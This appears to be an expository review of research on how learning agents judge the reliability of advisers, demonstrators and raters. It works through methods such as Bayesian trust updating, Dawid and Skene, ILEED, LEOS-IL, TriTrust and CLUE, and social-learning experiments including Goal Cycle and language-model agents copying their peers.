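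All of these methods require someone to learn the right answer. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this outcome-based updating and give the example of a pregnancy test, whose results doctors can compare with what happens later. But a witness in a criminal trial may describe a single event that nobody can check. With many demonstrations, a system may be able to estimate people's skill by comparing them with each other, but an agent with one adviser and no outcomes can judge that adviser only against its own opinion.

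### Judging a source by one's own opinion

People do use their own opinions in this way. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, had participants read claims such as that the best remedy for a severe cough is lots to drink or, in another version, valium. Participants judged a source less reliable after it made an unexpected claim. This seems sensible, since someone who says the Earth is flat is probably a poor guide to other things.

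The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann model this by supposing that a source is either reliable or answers at random. Hearing a claim then changes both the listener's belief in the claim and their trust in the source. In one version of their model, an agent is 95% sure that the answer to a question is A. It thinks there is an 80% chance that a human adviser is reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, and a 20% chance that the adviser picks A or B at random. The adviser says B.

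If A is true, the adviser had a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 of saying B. If B is true, the probability was 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. By Bayes' rule, the agent's new belief in A is

(0.95 × 0.18) / (0.95 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 0.82) ≈ 0.81

Its trust in the adviser changes too. A reliable adviser would have said B with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, and the overall probability of hearing B was 0.212. The new probability that the adviser is reliable is therefore

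(0.8 × 0.14) / 0.212 ≈ 0.53

The agent remains fairly confident in A, but now rates the adviser as only slightly more likely to be reliable than not. If the same thing happens on two more questions where the agent is equally sure, its trust in the adviser falls to 0.24 and then to 0.08.

These changes are reasonable if the agent is right 95% of the time. But if it is right only 60% of the time while still feeling 95% sure, and the adviser is right 90% of the time, they will disagree on about 42% of questions, usually because the agent is wrong. The agent takes each disagreement as evidence against the adviser, and the agreements aren't frequent enough to offset this. After 50 questions with 21 disagreements, its trust in the adviser has fallen from 0.8 to less than 0.0001. Even an adviser who was never wrong would lose the agent's trust, because the two would still disagree on 40% of questions.

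The harm comes from overconfidence rather than from low accuracy itself. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate experts' competence from how often they expect to agree with them. If the agent is right with probability *q* and the adviser with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, they agree on a two-answer question with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

In the example, the agent and its adviser agree 58% of the time. If the agent knows that its own accuracy, *q*, is 0.6, it can solve the equation and correctly conclude that the adviser is right 90% of the time. If it thinks *q* is 0.95, the same equation gives only 59%. To judge its adviser from agreement alone, an agent needs to know how often it is right, and it can't learn that from its own confidence.

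In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst an unreliable source can do is answer at random, so the agent ends up ignoring it. A model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which von Sydow and colleagues studied, also allows for sources that are systematically wrong. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the source's reliability, from 0 to 1, and uses its average, τ, to update its belief in a claim *h* that the source has made:

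new P(h) = τP(h) / [τP(h) + (1 − τ)(1 − P(h))]

Once τ falls below 0.5, the agent treats the source's claims as evidence for the opposite. Two disagreements can be enough to cause this. Suppose τ starts at 0.67 and the source contradicts the agent on separate questions, each of which the agent is 95% sure about. With the starting distribution that von Sydow and colleagues used, τ falls to 0.52 after the first disagreement and 0.42 after the second. A third disagreement then raises the agent's confidence in its own answer from 95% to 96.3%, so the source can no longer correct the agent by disagreeing with it.

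*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) found similar effects in simulated groups of agents. It compared agents that updated trust using Olsson's model with agents that always assumed their sources were right 66% of the time. Both kinds aimed only to be accurate. They received noisy evidence about one claim, and some also exchanged opinions. Updating trust made surprisingly little difference to accuracy, but it made groups more likely to split into opposing camps, each almost certain of its view. Among agents that didn't communicate, only those that updated trust split. Communication made splitting more common for both kinds, especially in larger networks.

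Checking claims against one's own beliefs can help. Von Sydow and colleagues report that agents that updated their trust did somewhat better than agents with fixed trust when they started with accurate information about how likely the claim was to be true. The method therefore helps most when the agent already has good independent grounds for its opinion. *We Might Be Wrong* (2019) describes the danger of this method as a kind of confirmation bias, and notes that tracking outcomes avoids it.

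### How many checks are enough

An agent still needs to observe outcomes, however many advisers it has. If eight raters prefer answer B and two prefer A, the agent can't tell from the ratings alone whether the eight are honest and the two corrupt, or the reverse. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, use this kind of symmetry to argue that no way of combining ratings can reliably find the right answer when corrupt raters may be in the majority. The argument applies to agents that don't know that most raters are reversing their answers, because an agent that knew this could do the opposite of what they said.

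Ghasemi and Crowley's method checks a small proportion of cases against the truth to learn when each rater is reliable. In their simulation, two of ten raters were honest, three told the truth in some situations and reversed their ratings in others, and five gave every action a high rating. Taking the median rating worked even worse than a standard method that trusted everyone. Their method learned to rely on the honest raters, and gave the three inconsistent raters more weight in situations where they told the truth. It failed when it could check fewer than about 1% of cases, improved steeply up to about 5%, and gained little from further checks. These figures come from an artificial setting in which nobody could corrupt the checks.

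They also compare trusting a corrupt rater with distrusting an honest one. Trusting a corrupt rater biases the agent's estimates, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. Distrusting an honest rater only discards useful data, so the agent learns more slowly. If it keeps only a quarter of the honest feedback, its uncertainty doubles. It therefore seems better to err towards distrust, but only as long as the agent still uses some honest feedback. An agent that distrusts all its honest raters can learn only from the checks.

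### Learning from people with different goals

In their grid-search simulations, Lee and colleagues used SCALE (Social Correlation–Adjusted LEarning), a model that learns how far to trust demonstrators who may want different things. A SCALE agent can compare its own rewards with those of its peers, unlike an agent that judges advice only by its own opinion.

The agent predicts the reward on unexplored squares from nearby squares that someone has tried. Its statistical method, a Gaussian process, treats rewards on neighbouring squares as similar and gives a measure of uncertainty with every prediction. SCALE extends this to other people's rewards by multiplying two numbers:

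influence of a peer's result = closeness of the squares × correlation with the peer

Strictly, the product of closeness and correlation is the covariance from which the Gaussian process calculates each result's influence. In the landscapes that Lee and colleagues generated, squares two steps apart had a closeness of 0.61. If the correlation is +0.6, the product for a peer's result two squares away is 0.36, so a high reward for the peer raises the agent's expectations. If the correlation is −0.6, the product is −0.36 and the peer's high reward lowers them, while a correlation of zero means the result has no effect.

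To estimate the correlation, the agent looks at the squares a peer has visited. It predicts the rewards there twice, once from its own results and once from the peer's, and measures how far the two sets of predictions rise and fall together. Squares where both predictions are more certain count for more. The result, *r*, then adjusts the agent's current estimate, ρ:

new ρ = old ρ + 0.05 × (r − old ρ)

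Because the step is always 5%, old evidence fades, and an observation loses half its influence after about 14 choices. The estimate also moves slowly at first. If every comparison gave exactly 0.6, an agent starting at zero would reach only 0.24 after ten choices and 0.47 after thirty.

In Lee and colleagues' 50,000 simulations of 30 choices each, the average error in the estimated correlations fell from about 0.4 to about 0.2, so SCALE's strong results didn't depend on exact estimates. In another 50,000 runs, agents met the same three peers in five successive landscapes, made 15 choices in each, and carried over what they had learned about those peers. Their rewards rose from round to round, although the error in their starting estimates levelled off at about 0.25. Lee and colleagues suspect that the agents reacted too much to noise within each round, and propose updating trust more slowly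 than other beliefs. SCALE still beat an agent that ignored its peers at every tested combination of step size and noise.

Two other agents had inverted trust. The first treated the similar peer as opposed and the opposed peer as similar, and never revised these beliefs. It earned much less than an agent that learned alone. The second used the older, noise-based model, treating the similar peer's results as very noisy and the other two peers' results as almost exact. It also did badly, but the first agent lost more. Both kept making long jumps across the grid after better-informed agents had settled on good squares, because their peers' results continued to contradict their own.

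SCALE avoided this partly because it started with no trust in anyone and could compare its own rewards with its peers'. The simulations also kept each peer's preferences fixed and had the peers learn alone, so an agent never faced a peer whose goals changed or several peers repeating the same mistake.

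## Estimating the skill of demonstrators from mixed data

A SCALE agent can compare its own rewards with its peers', but a robot that learns from recordings often has no rewards to compare. Its developers may have collected the recordings from many people without knowing how skilled any of them were. Roboturk, a collection of robot-control demonstrations, came from 54 people. Often the only clue to a recording's quality is who made it.

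Plain imitation ignores that clue and averages all the demonstrators' behaviour, faults included. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* with two demonstrators who choose among three actions. In one situation, the best policy picks the first action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. One demonstrator follows this policy, while the other picks the three actions 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. A program that imitates both demonstrators picks the actions 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. In another situation the demonstrators swap roles, so the recordings contain ideal behaviour for both situations, but the program again lands halfway between the two demonstrators.

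### Error rates without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) had already addressed a similar problem in medicine, that of estimating how often different observers made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the true answers. The method estimates each observer's error rates by comparing their responses with the likely answers, then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem to make fewer errors. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

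A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal answer the same yes-or-no questions, make independent errors, and are as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Ana and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%. If two people are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, the earlier formula for how often they agree can be rearranged as

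2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.48 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cal, and 0.12 for Ben and Cal. Multiplying Ana's two values and dividing by the value for the other pair leaves only Ana's accuracy:

(2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

So 2p − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 60%. If it is −0.8, they are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Both sets fit the data equally well, and the only reason to prefer the higher one is the assumption that people are usually right.

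Demonstrations are harder to compare than answers. Beliaev and colleagues point out that two demonstrators may never face the same situation, that each action affects which situations come next, and that a situation may have several good actions.

### Treating poor skill as randomness

The method that Beliaev and colleagues developed, called ILEED, gets around this by assuming that every demonstrator mixes the best policy with random choice:

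probability of an action = ρ × best policy's probability + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

Here ρ is the demonstrator's expertise, from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). The weaker demonstrator in the example has an expertise of about 0.14, because 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86 / 3 ≈ 0.4.

A demonstrator's expertise can vary with the situation. The program gives each situation a list of numbers for how much it depends on various skills, and each demonstrator a matching list for how good they are at those skills. To estimate a demonstrator's expertise in a situation, it multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The program learns both lists during training, adjusting them together with the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. A demonstrator's choices have less influence on the policy in situations where the program estimates that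 they have little expertise.

Different combinations of policy and expertise can fit the same recordings. In the example's first situation, the best policy could also be to always pick the first action, if the demonstrators' expertise were 0.7 and 0.1 rather than 1 and 0.14. Beliaev and colleagues show that links between situations can rule out such alternatives, provided the program knows which skills each situation needs. In another situation, which needs both demonstrators' skills, neither demonstrator ever picks the first action. Random choices would sometimes include it, so both must have an expertise close to 1 there. The first demonstrator is poor at one of the two skills and so must be extremely good at the other. This rules out an expertise of 0.7 in the first situation, which needs only that skill.

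ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. In one simulated test, an agent had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles, and only one of its ten demonstrators was competent. ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for behaviour cloning. But when all ten demonstrators were competent, behaviour cloning still scored only 0.63 to ILEED's 0.94, so ILEED's advantage can't have come entirely from picking out good demonstrators.

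The gains were smaller with human data. Six people of varying skill guided a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of their recordings, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the strongest rival imitation method. With all the recordings, the two methods tied at 78%. ILEED also correctly ranked five groups of online chess players by skill without being given the rules of chess, although its estimates for the top two groups were almost identical.

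Letting expertise vary with the situation mattered in only one experiment. In it, an agent had to complete three tasks in a row, and each of its three demonstrators was expert at one task and almost random at the others. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.19 for a version of ILEED that gave each demonstrator a single level of expertise.

ILEED's weak point is its assumption that poor demonstrators act randomly. If learner drivers all brake too late, a program that treats randomness as the sign of low skill may rate them as experts, because their mistake is consistent. ILEED also can't represent an anti-expert, because its lowest level of expertise is random choice.

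### Judging actions by who took them

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Imitating the Imperfect*. Their method, LEOS-IL, treats the recordings as a mixture of an optimal and a suboptimal pattern of behaviour, and the suboptimal pattern can be perfectly consistent. Demonstrators differ only in how often they follow each pattern. Someone with an expertise of 0.9 follows the optimal one 90% of the time.

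No one has marked which actions are optimal, but the program knows who took each one. It therefore trains a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to guess which demonstrator produced a given action in a given situation. Suppose Dana has an expertise of 0.9, Eli has an expertise of 0.1, and both made the same number of recordings. If *f* is the probability that an action came from the optimal pattern, then

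probability that Dana took it = 0.9f + 0.1(1 − f)

If the classifier gives Dana a probability of 0.7, *f* is 0.75. The program can therefore learn how good an action is by learning to guess who took it. This only works if demonstrators differ in expertise, because if Dana and Eli were equally skilled, guessing which of them took an action would give no information about its quality.

The expertise levels are unknown at first, so the program starts with random ones and alternates between two steps, as Dawid and Skene's method does. First, it trains the model that scores actions, using the current expertise levels. Then it sets each demonstrator's expertise to the share of their actions that score above 0.5. Because the program learns from its own labels, it can reinforce its mistakes, and it sometimes gives everyone nearly the same expertise. When that happens, it restarts with new random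 levels.

The agent then practises in a simulator, with a reward based on the scores. Meanwhile, the scoring model keeps learning, partly by treating the agent's actions as examples of suboptimal behaviour. The program relabels the recordings with the updated model.

### Which group is the skilled one

The classifier's guesses fit a second explanation equally well. If Dana's expertise is 0.1 and Eli's is 0.9, the probability that Dana took an action is 0.1*f* + 0.9(1 − *f*). A guess of 0.7 then means that *f* is 0.25 instead of 0.75. Every prediction about who does what stays the same, but good and bad actions are swapped. The program can separate the two patterns of behaviour, but more recordings wouldn't show which one is skilled, because both explanations predict the same recordings.

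The program needs an anchor, some information from outside the recordings, to identify which pattern is which. LEOS-IL asks an expert to check a few of its labels. If most are wrong, it swaps all the labels and changes each expertise level α to 1 − α. Pan and colleagues used five checks, but one worked about as well because the program had usually separated the two patterns almost perfectly.

Ratings have the same ambiguity. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe TriTrust, a system that learns a reward from people who compare two examples of behaviour and choose the better one. It predicts that rater *k* will prefer example A to example B with probability

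σ(α_k × [R(A) − R(B)])

R is the learned reward, α_k is the system's trust in the rater, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If α_k is negative, the system treats the rater's choices as evidence for the opposite choices. Reversing the signs of R and every α_k leaves the predictions unchanged, but an agent trained on the reversed reward would learn to do the wrong thing.

TriTrust relies on a majority of raters instead of an expert. It starts by trusting everyone equally and giving every example the same reward, so its first update follows whichever side has more raters. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, who tended to prefer the worse example, it always found the right direction, but it never did with one reliable rater and three adversarial ones. Hosseini and colleagues also tried every possible mix of ten raters, and TriTrust was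 right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. Raters who answered at random made little difference. A majority offers weak protection if attackers can coordinate, and even an honest majority helps only if TriTrust starts from a neutral position. When the reward started at large random values, TriTrust was right in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one adversarial one.

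### How well LEOS-IL works

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four simulated bodies, including a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged walker. Six simulated demonstrators supplied 5,000 actions each. When their expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, LEOS-IL's estimates of it were off by less than 0.004 on average. The resulting agents earned at least twice as much reward as agents trained on the same recordings by any competing method. With the ant, the LEOS-IL agent earned 6,085 and the ILEED agent earned 1,428, while the policy that supplied the optimal actions earned 6,766.

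In a harder test, expertise ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15. Nine out of ten actions were suboptimal, so a method that assumed most behaviour was good would have picked the wrong pattern. LEOS-IL ranked the demonstrators correctly but overestimated all of them. Depending on the body, only 43% to 79% of the actions it labelled optimal were optimal. Relabelling during practice raised this to 88% to 99.9%. The ant still earned 5,932 with relabelling, compared with only 3,316 without it.

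These results depend on Pan and colleagues telling the program what share of the actions to treat as optimal during practice. They used the true share, which a real user might not know. In the harder test, raising this setting from 10% to 20% cut the ant's reward to 1,756, while lowering it to 5% made almost no difference. A user who doesn't know the true share should therefore guess low.

The recordings also matched the method's assumptions unusually well, because every demonstrator's suboptimal actions came from the same half-trained policy, whereas real people have different bad habits. The comparison with ILEED is uneven, since ILEED learned only from recordings while LEOS-IL could also practise. On a simulated swimmer, ILEED's best policy during training got a higher reward than LEOS-IL's final policies (345 against 305), but ILEED's final policies averaged 17, and a developer would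 have needed the true reward to know when to stop training.

### Learning whom to trust from reward

An agent that receives rewards can use them to check its advisers. In *Should I Trust You?*, Love, Ajoodha and Rosman imagine a robot that looks after a frail patient and has to learn when to take actions such as calling for help or giving medicine. Nurses and other carers give it advice, some of which may be wrong. Their method, CLUE (Cautiously Learning with Unreliable Experts), applies to decisions where one choice doesn't affect the next situation.

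The agent estimates the reward for each action in each situation. When an adviser recommends an action, the agent marks the advice as correct if that action has the highest estimated reward. It then updates its estimate of the adviser's reliability using the beta-binomial rule. When the same situation comes up again, the agent combines all the advice it has received for that situation. It follows the best-supported recommendation with a probability equal to its confidence in that recommendation, but ignores the advice if its confidence is below 25%.

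CLUE therefore judges advisers by the agent's own estimates of which actions are best, which gradually improve as it receives rewards. The agent in the tests had plenty of time to improve them, since it made 80,000 decisions across 1,024 situations with eight possible actions, or about ten for each combination. When it wasn't following advice, it also acted mostly at random at first. An agent with less experience might keep marking good advice as wrong because it had never tried the recommended action.

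Love and colleagues compared CLUE with an agent that received no advice and one that always followed advice. When the adviser was always right, CLUE learned faster than the unadvised agent but more slowly than the one that always followed advice. When the adviser was always wrong, the agent that always followed advice never learned a good policy, while CLUE did almost exactly as well as the unadvised agent. CLUE's final reliability estimates were 0.91 for the first adviser and 0.02 for the second.

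CLUE learned even faster from a panel of seven advisers, whose reliability ranged from 0 to 1, than from a single perfect one. It ranked all seven correctly, but rated the perfect adviser at only 0.82 and the one who was always wrong at 0.11. One likely reason for these inaccurate ratings is that it never discarded its poor early judgements. *Harnessing the wisdom of an unreliable crowd for autonomous decision making*, by Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, describes a version in which old judgements count for less over time and the agent follows advice only when exploring, so that it can become better than its advisers.

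They also changed how the agent combines advice. With eight actions, an adviser who is right 20% of the time does better than chance (12.5%). But the original formula made this adviser's recommended action only a quarter as likely to be best as each of the others. The new formula spreads the remaining 80% over the other seven actions, which makes the recommended action 1.75 times as likely as each alternative.

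All of these advisers were simulated and, unlike real people, each had the same reliability at all times and in all situations. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, let trust vary with the situation. The method in *Learning to Trust* adapts when an adviser's reliability changes, in tasks where each action affects what happens next.

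### What each method needs

Even a flawless demonstration can be useless to a learner with a different body. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (Cao and Sadigh, 2021) gives the example of a three-joint robot arm learning from a seven-joint one. The paper's method has the learner try to reproduce each demonstration in a simulator, and gives less weight to those the learner can't follow closely. It also favours demonstrations that earned more reward, so it requires the total reward for each one.

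| Method | What it learns from | How it tells good from bad |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | Several people's answers to the same questions | Agreement, if people are usually right |
| ILEED | Recordings and who made them | Assumes that poor demonstrators act randomly |
| LEOS-IL | Recordings, who made them, and practice in a simulator | At least one check by an expert |
| TriTrust | Comparisons and who made them | Assumes that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones |
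| CLUE | Advice and the agent's own experience | Reward |
| Cao and Sadigh | Recordings and practice in a simulator | The total reward of each recording |

Reward gives the most direct evidence, but the agent may have to make mistakes to get it, and a care robot's mistakes could hurt a patient. A few expert checks carry much less risk, but they are enough for LEOS-IL only if the two patterns it finds are skilled and unskilled behaviour. For example, if a collection of driving recordings came from equally good drivers, some of whom like to drive fast and some of whom like a gentle ride, LEOS-IL could separate the two styles. An expert who preferred speed would then lead it to label gentle driving as suboptimal. It would be treating a difference in preference as a difference in skill, and passengers who wanted a gentle ride would get a fast one.

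## How reinforcement learners come to follow other agents

Methods such as CLUE and LEOS-IL explicitly estimate how good each adviser or demonstrator is. An agent can also learn to follow a demonstrator without such an estimate, because following brings reward. Borsa and colleagues showed this with agents whose programs did not mark the teacher as another agent, so it appeared only as one more moving object in the picture.

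### Following for reward alone

In the main experiment, the learner had to reach a goal in one of the eight corners of two connected rooms. The teacher knew which corner held the goal and walked to it, then reappeared somewhere else and walked to it again.

When the learner could see the goal, the teacher didn't affect how fast it learned or how well it finally performed. With an invisible goal, the learner at first did no better with a teacher than alone, but later in training it began to use the teacher's movements and improved sharply. The best a learner could do without a teacher was to visit the corners in turn.

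Following is harder for an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings, because it has to keep the teacher in view. Learners with this limited view got no benefit from the teacher in a single room. In two or more rooms, where searching took longer, they learned to find the teacher, get close and follow it to the goal. They could then do the same in a nine-room building without further training.

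Reward can also train an agent to do something other than follow. In one test, the learner chose between two fruits that looked identical to it. One was worth +1 to the learner and −1 to the teacher, and the other was the reverse. The teacher knew which was which and went to the one it preferred, and a learner with memory learned to take the other. In a second test, both agents wanted the same fruit, but the teacher couldn't tell the fruits apart either and picked at random. The teacher briefly changed colour after eating, and the colour depended on whether the fruit was good. The learner learned to wait for the teacher to try a fruit, then went straight to the good one.

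### A game that punishes exploration

In the room experiments, the teacher helped when it knew something that the learner couldn't see. Ndousse and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could also learn from experts whose only advantage was skill. Their game, Goal Cycle, is the two-dimensional version of the sphere game. It has three identical goal tiles on a 13-by-13 grid and a penalty of 1.5 points for a wrong tile.

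After the first tile, an agent has an even chance of guessing the next one. A guess is therefore worth, on average,

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 points

A guess loses a quarter of a point on average, but a skilled agent should still guess, because one guess reveals the order and lets it collect points for the rest of the episode. An agent that hasn't yet learned to use this information only loses points by guessing, so training discourages it from guessing. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty, the average guess gained half a point, and agents learned to find the order themselves instead of relying on the experts around them.

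Ndousse and colleagues trained the experts with a low penalty at first and raised it gradually. An agent can therefore learn Goal Cycle without a demonstrator if the penalty starts low enough.

The game sets each agent's colour, its artificial sign of prestige, from a running score *c*, which shrinks by 1% per step, goes up by one with each reward and drops to zero after a penalty. The share of blue in the agent's colour is

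1 / (1 + e^(−c))

This gives 50% blue at a score of zero, 73% after one reward and about 95% after three in quick succession. The paper describes unsuccessful agents as red, but its formula makes them an even mix of red and blue. Because a penalty resets the score to zero, an expert that is still testing orders looks much like a beginner. The colour therefore also helps an observer judge when the expert has found the right order.

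### Why watching can leave no trace

Ordinary reinforcement learners failed to learn from the experts, and Ndousse and colleagues explain why with a simpler example. In it, an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. A novice is unlikely to open the door by chance, but it may see an expert do it.

A standard way to train the novice is to make each action it took more or less likely according to the reward that followed:

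change to the policy = sum over all steps of (change that makes the action more likely × reward collected afterwards)

If the novice never reached the goal in that episode, every term in the sum is zero, so its network doesn't change even though it watched the expert open the door. Methods that learn by predicting future reward have a similar problem. A novice that has never earned a reward learns to predict zero everywhere. Zero also fits its experience of the open door, so it can predict correctly without learning what doors do.

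In Goal Cycle, an agent always gets a point for the first tile it enters, so its total reward is not zero. But if it then stops, it earns nothing more for the rest of the episode, when it could be learning from the expert.

Ndousse and colleagues repaired this by giving the network a second task. From its current view and the action it is about to take, it has to predict its next view, and training reduces the error

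average of |actual next view − predicted next view|

The first time an expert opens the door, the network's prediction is wrong, and correcting the error changes the network even though no agent has earned a reward. The prediction task and the policy share the layers that process the image, so the policy can use what the network learns about doors and experts to choose actions. To predict well, the network also has to anticipate where other agents will go, but the prediction task doesn't reward copying them.

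### Letting the expert pay

Ndousse and colleagues trained each type of agent five times from different random starting points. Agents that had the prediction task but trained alone still stopped after one tile, as did ordinary learners trained beside experts. Agents that had both experts and the prediction task either did well or failed completely, and most eventually scored higher than the experts. Having agents reproduce their current view instead of predicting the next one helped less.

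The successful learners beat the experts by waiting while an expert tried the tiles and incurred the penalties for its mistakes, then following it once it had found the order. This is the same strategy as letting the teacher taste the fruit. It also has the weakness behind Rogers' paradox, because a group consisting only of such learners would have no one to find the order for the others.

With imperfect experts, the learners still did better than agents that trained alone, but only one run in five surpassed the experts. Ndousse and colleagues also tested trained learners in a maze with the experts and two agents that moved at random. The learners still outperformed the comparison agents. This is only mild evidence of selective trust, because random movement is about the easiest kind of bad guidance to recognise. A demonstrator that went straight to the wrong place would have been a harder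 test.

The learners had picked up a general habit of using experts. When Ndousse and colleagues moved them to a game with four goals, and to two larger environments where walls hid a single goal, they followed the new experts there and did much better than agents that had trained alone. Agents trained by behaviour cloning did worse than the original three-goal experts in all three environments. Those experts were themselves poor guides in the four-goal game, where they kept visiting tiles in the wrong order and ended with large negative scores.

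Ndousse and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed learners could see signs of other agents' success. These signs were also accurate, because the game set each agent's colour from its actual rewards. The paper reports no runs without the colours, so it is unclear how much the learners depended on them.

An agent without such a cue can judge others by what happens when it takes their advice. Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, had groups of beginners practise the same task in separate copies of its environment. At each step an agent could ask the others what they would do, and it was more likely to act on suggestions from those it trusted. In one version it updated its trust in a peer with

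new trust = (1 − α) × old trust + α × (reward + discounted value of the situation it led to)

Derstroff and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the formula gives almost all the weight to the latest result. The groups learned to isolate peers that deliberately gave bad advice, while honest but weak peers could still help the others. However, the value in the formula is the agent's own estimate, which is poor early in training. The researchers warn that an agent relying only on such estimates may reject an expert's advice.

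### When the expert leaves

Borsa and colleagues found that when the teacher was absent and no goal was in sight, their followers waited in the first room for the teacher and did not try to leave. Although they had crossed the building many times behind the teacher, they had never needed to learn the layout.

In Goal Cycle, the dependence developed gradually. Ndousse and colleagues tracked one learner that trained beside experts but could at first solve the game alone. After about 500,000 episodes, it had come to rely on them. Its score with experts present kept rising, while its score alone fell because it no longer explored without an expert to follow. This was a cautious policy, given the penalty for wrong guesses.

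Both teams ended the dependence by removing the experts for part of the training. Borsa and colleagues hid the teacher with a probability of 25%, raised this to 50% after 250,000 steps, and then to 75% and 100%, by which point the agent could manage on its own. Ndousse and colleagues switched their learner at about 500,000 episodes to a mixture of 75% solo episodes and 25% with experts. It kept its ability to play alone and still followed experts when they were there. It also did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

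The mixture looks like the better design if experts will sometimes be available later, because a schedule that ends with no teacher gives the agent no reason to keep watching for one. The evidence is thin, though, because Ndousse and colleagues showed it in a single run and did not compare proportions.

Solo practice may matter less for an agent that learns how its environment works while it follows. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, the learner whose performance collapsed after the expert left had copied the expert's movements without building a map. Another learner copied in the same way but also recorded which moves led where, and used this map to rehearse between moves. It kept improving after the expert left and eventually overtook the learners that had added the expert's choices to their own estimates of value.

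### Learning when to copy

An agent with a good hint needs to know when to prefer another agent's judgement. The simulated agents of Barfuss and colleagues learned this from reward. Each receives a strong or weak hint about whether the world is in state A or B, then gains a point for naming the right state or loses one for naming the wrong state. The second agent also sees the first agent's choice. At first, the agents don't know what the hints mean or whether the other agent is any good.

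When A and B were equally likely, the second agent learned to copy when uncertain, at all but the lowest levels of noise. It followed its own hint when the hint was strong and copied the first agent when the hint was weak. At the noise level where social learning helped most, a strong hint is right 72% of the time and a weak one 56%. The first agent can only go by its own hint, strong or weak, so its choice is right 64% of the time, more often than a weak hint but less often than a strong one. By copying only when its own hint is weak, the second agent is right 68% of the time. This raises the average reward per choice across both agents from 0.28 to 0.32, the 14% gain that Barfuss and colleagues report.

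The agents learned more complicated rules when one state was more likely than the other. When state A had a 58% probability and there was little noise, the second agent copied the first only if its own hint was weak and pointed to state B. With more noise, it copied whenever its hint was weak. With still more noise, the first agent began to ignore its own weak hints of B and choose A. This was sensible, but its choice now revealed less about what it had observed, so the second agent benefited less from watching it. At very high noise the first agent always chose A and the benefit disappeared, which shows that watching a demonstrator can be useless even when it makes the best available choices.

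Agents with an internal model of how the environment produces hints and rewards learned these rules roughly ten to a hundred times faster than agents without one. Two agents with models settled on their strategies about twice as fast as one learning alone, whereas two without models took about twice as long as one. Even so, pairs without models matched a lone agent's reward in about the time the lone agent needed, and spent the remaining time improving on it. Learning slowed most near the noise levels where the best strategy changed, because the old and new strategies earned almost the same reward there.

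The doubling in speed may not hold in real systems, because Barfuss and colleagues gave the agents perfect models from the start and assumed that watching another agent takes no time. A round with two choices therefore counted the same as a round with one.

### Language models that can copy their peers

Watching others takes a language model time, or at least tokens, the units of text it processes. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) had groups of ten agents spend 100 rounds choosing among 25 options with different average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at one peer's latest choice and payoff. A hand-written rule that learned whom to watch earned about 0.26 points more per round than a similar rule without access to peers.

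Given the same number of tokens, three small language models, with 14 to 20 billion parameters, did about as well with peers as without, or worse. They were reasonably good at choosing what to copy. When agents running on GPT-OSS-20B copied an option, it was better than their own best discovery in 93% of the cases that could be compared. But once agents could see a good option, the group converged on it and stopped looking for better ones. Deliberating over whom to watch also used up tokens they needed for making a choice. Agents running on Qwen3-14B failed to choose in 19% of rounds, compared with 2% when they had no peers to consider. Reserving tokens for the choice and forcing some independent search did not make the social groups outperform the solo ones.

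In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language model agents copied their neighbours more than people or other simulated agents did, but their copying was the most weakly linked to payoff.

The models in Jha and colleagues' experiment had fixed weights, so they could learn only from the record of earlier rounds they were shown. Training them on the results of their copying might work better, as it did for the agents in Goal Cycle. Larger models might also manage their budgets better.

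### What makes an agent follow or rely on itself

The clearest reason for an agent to learn to follow others is that exploring alone is risky or slow. Agents followed when wrong guesses lost points or the search covered several rooms, and they worked alone when mistakes carried no penalty or the goal was visible.

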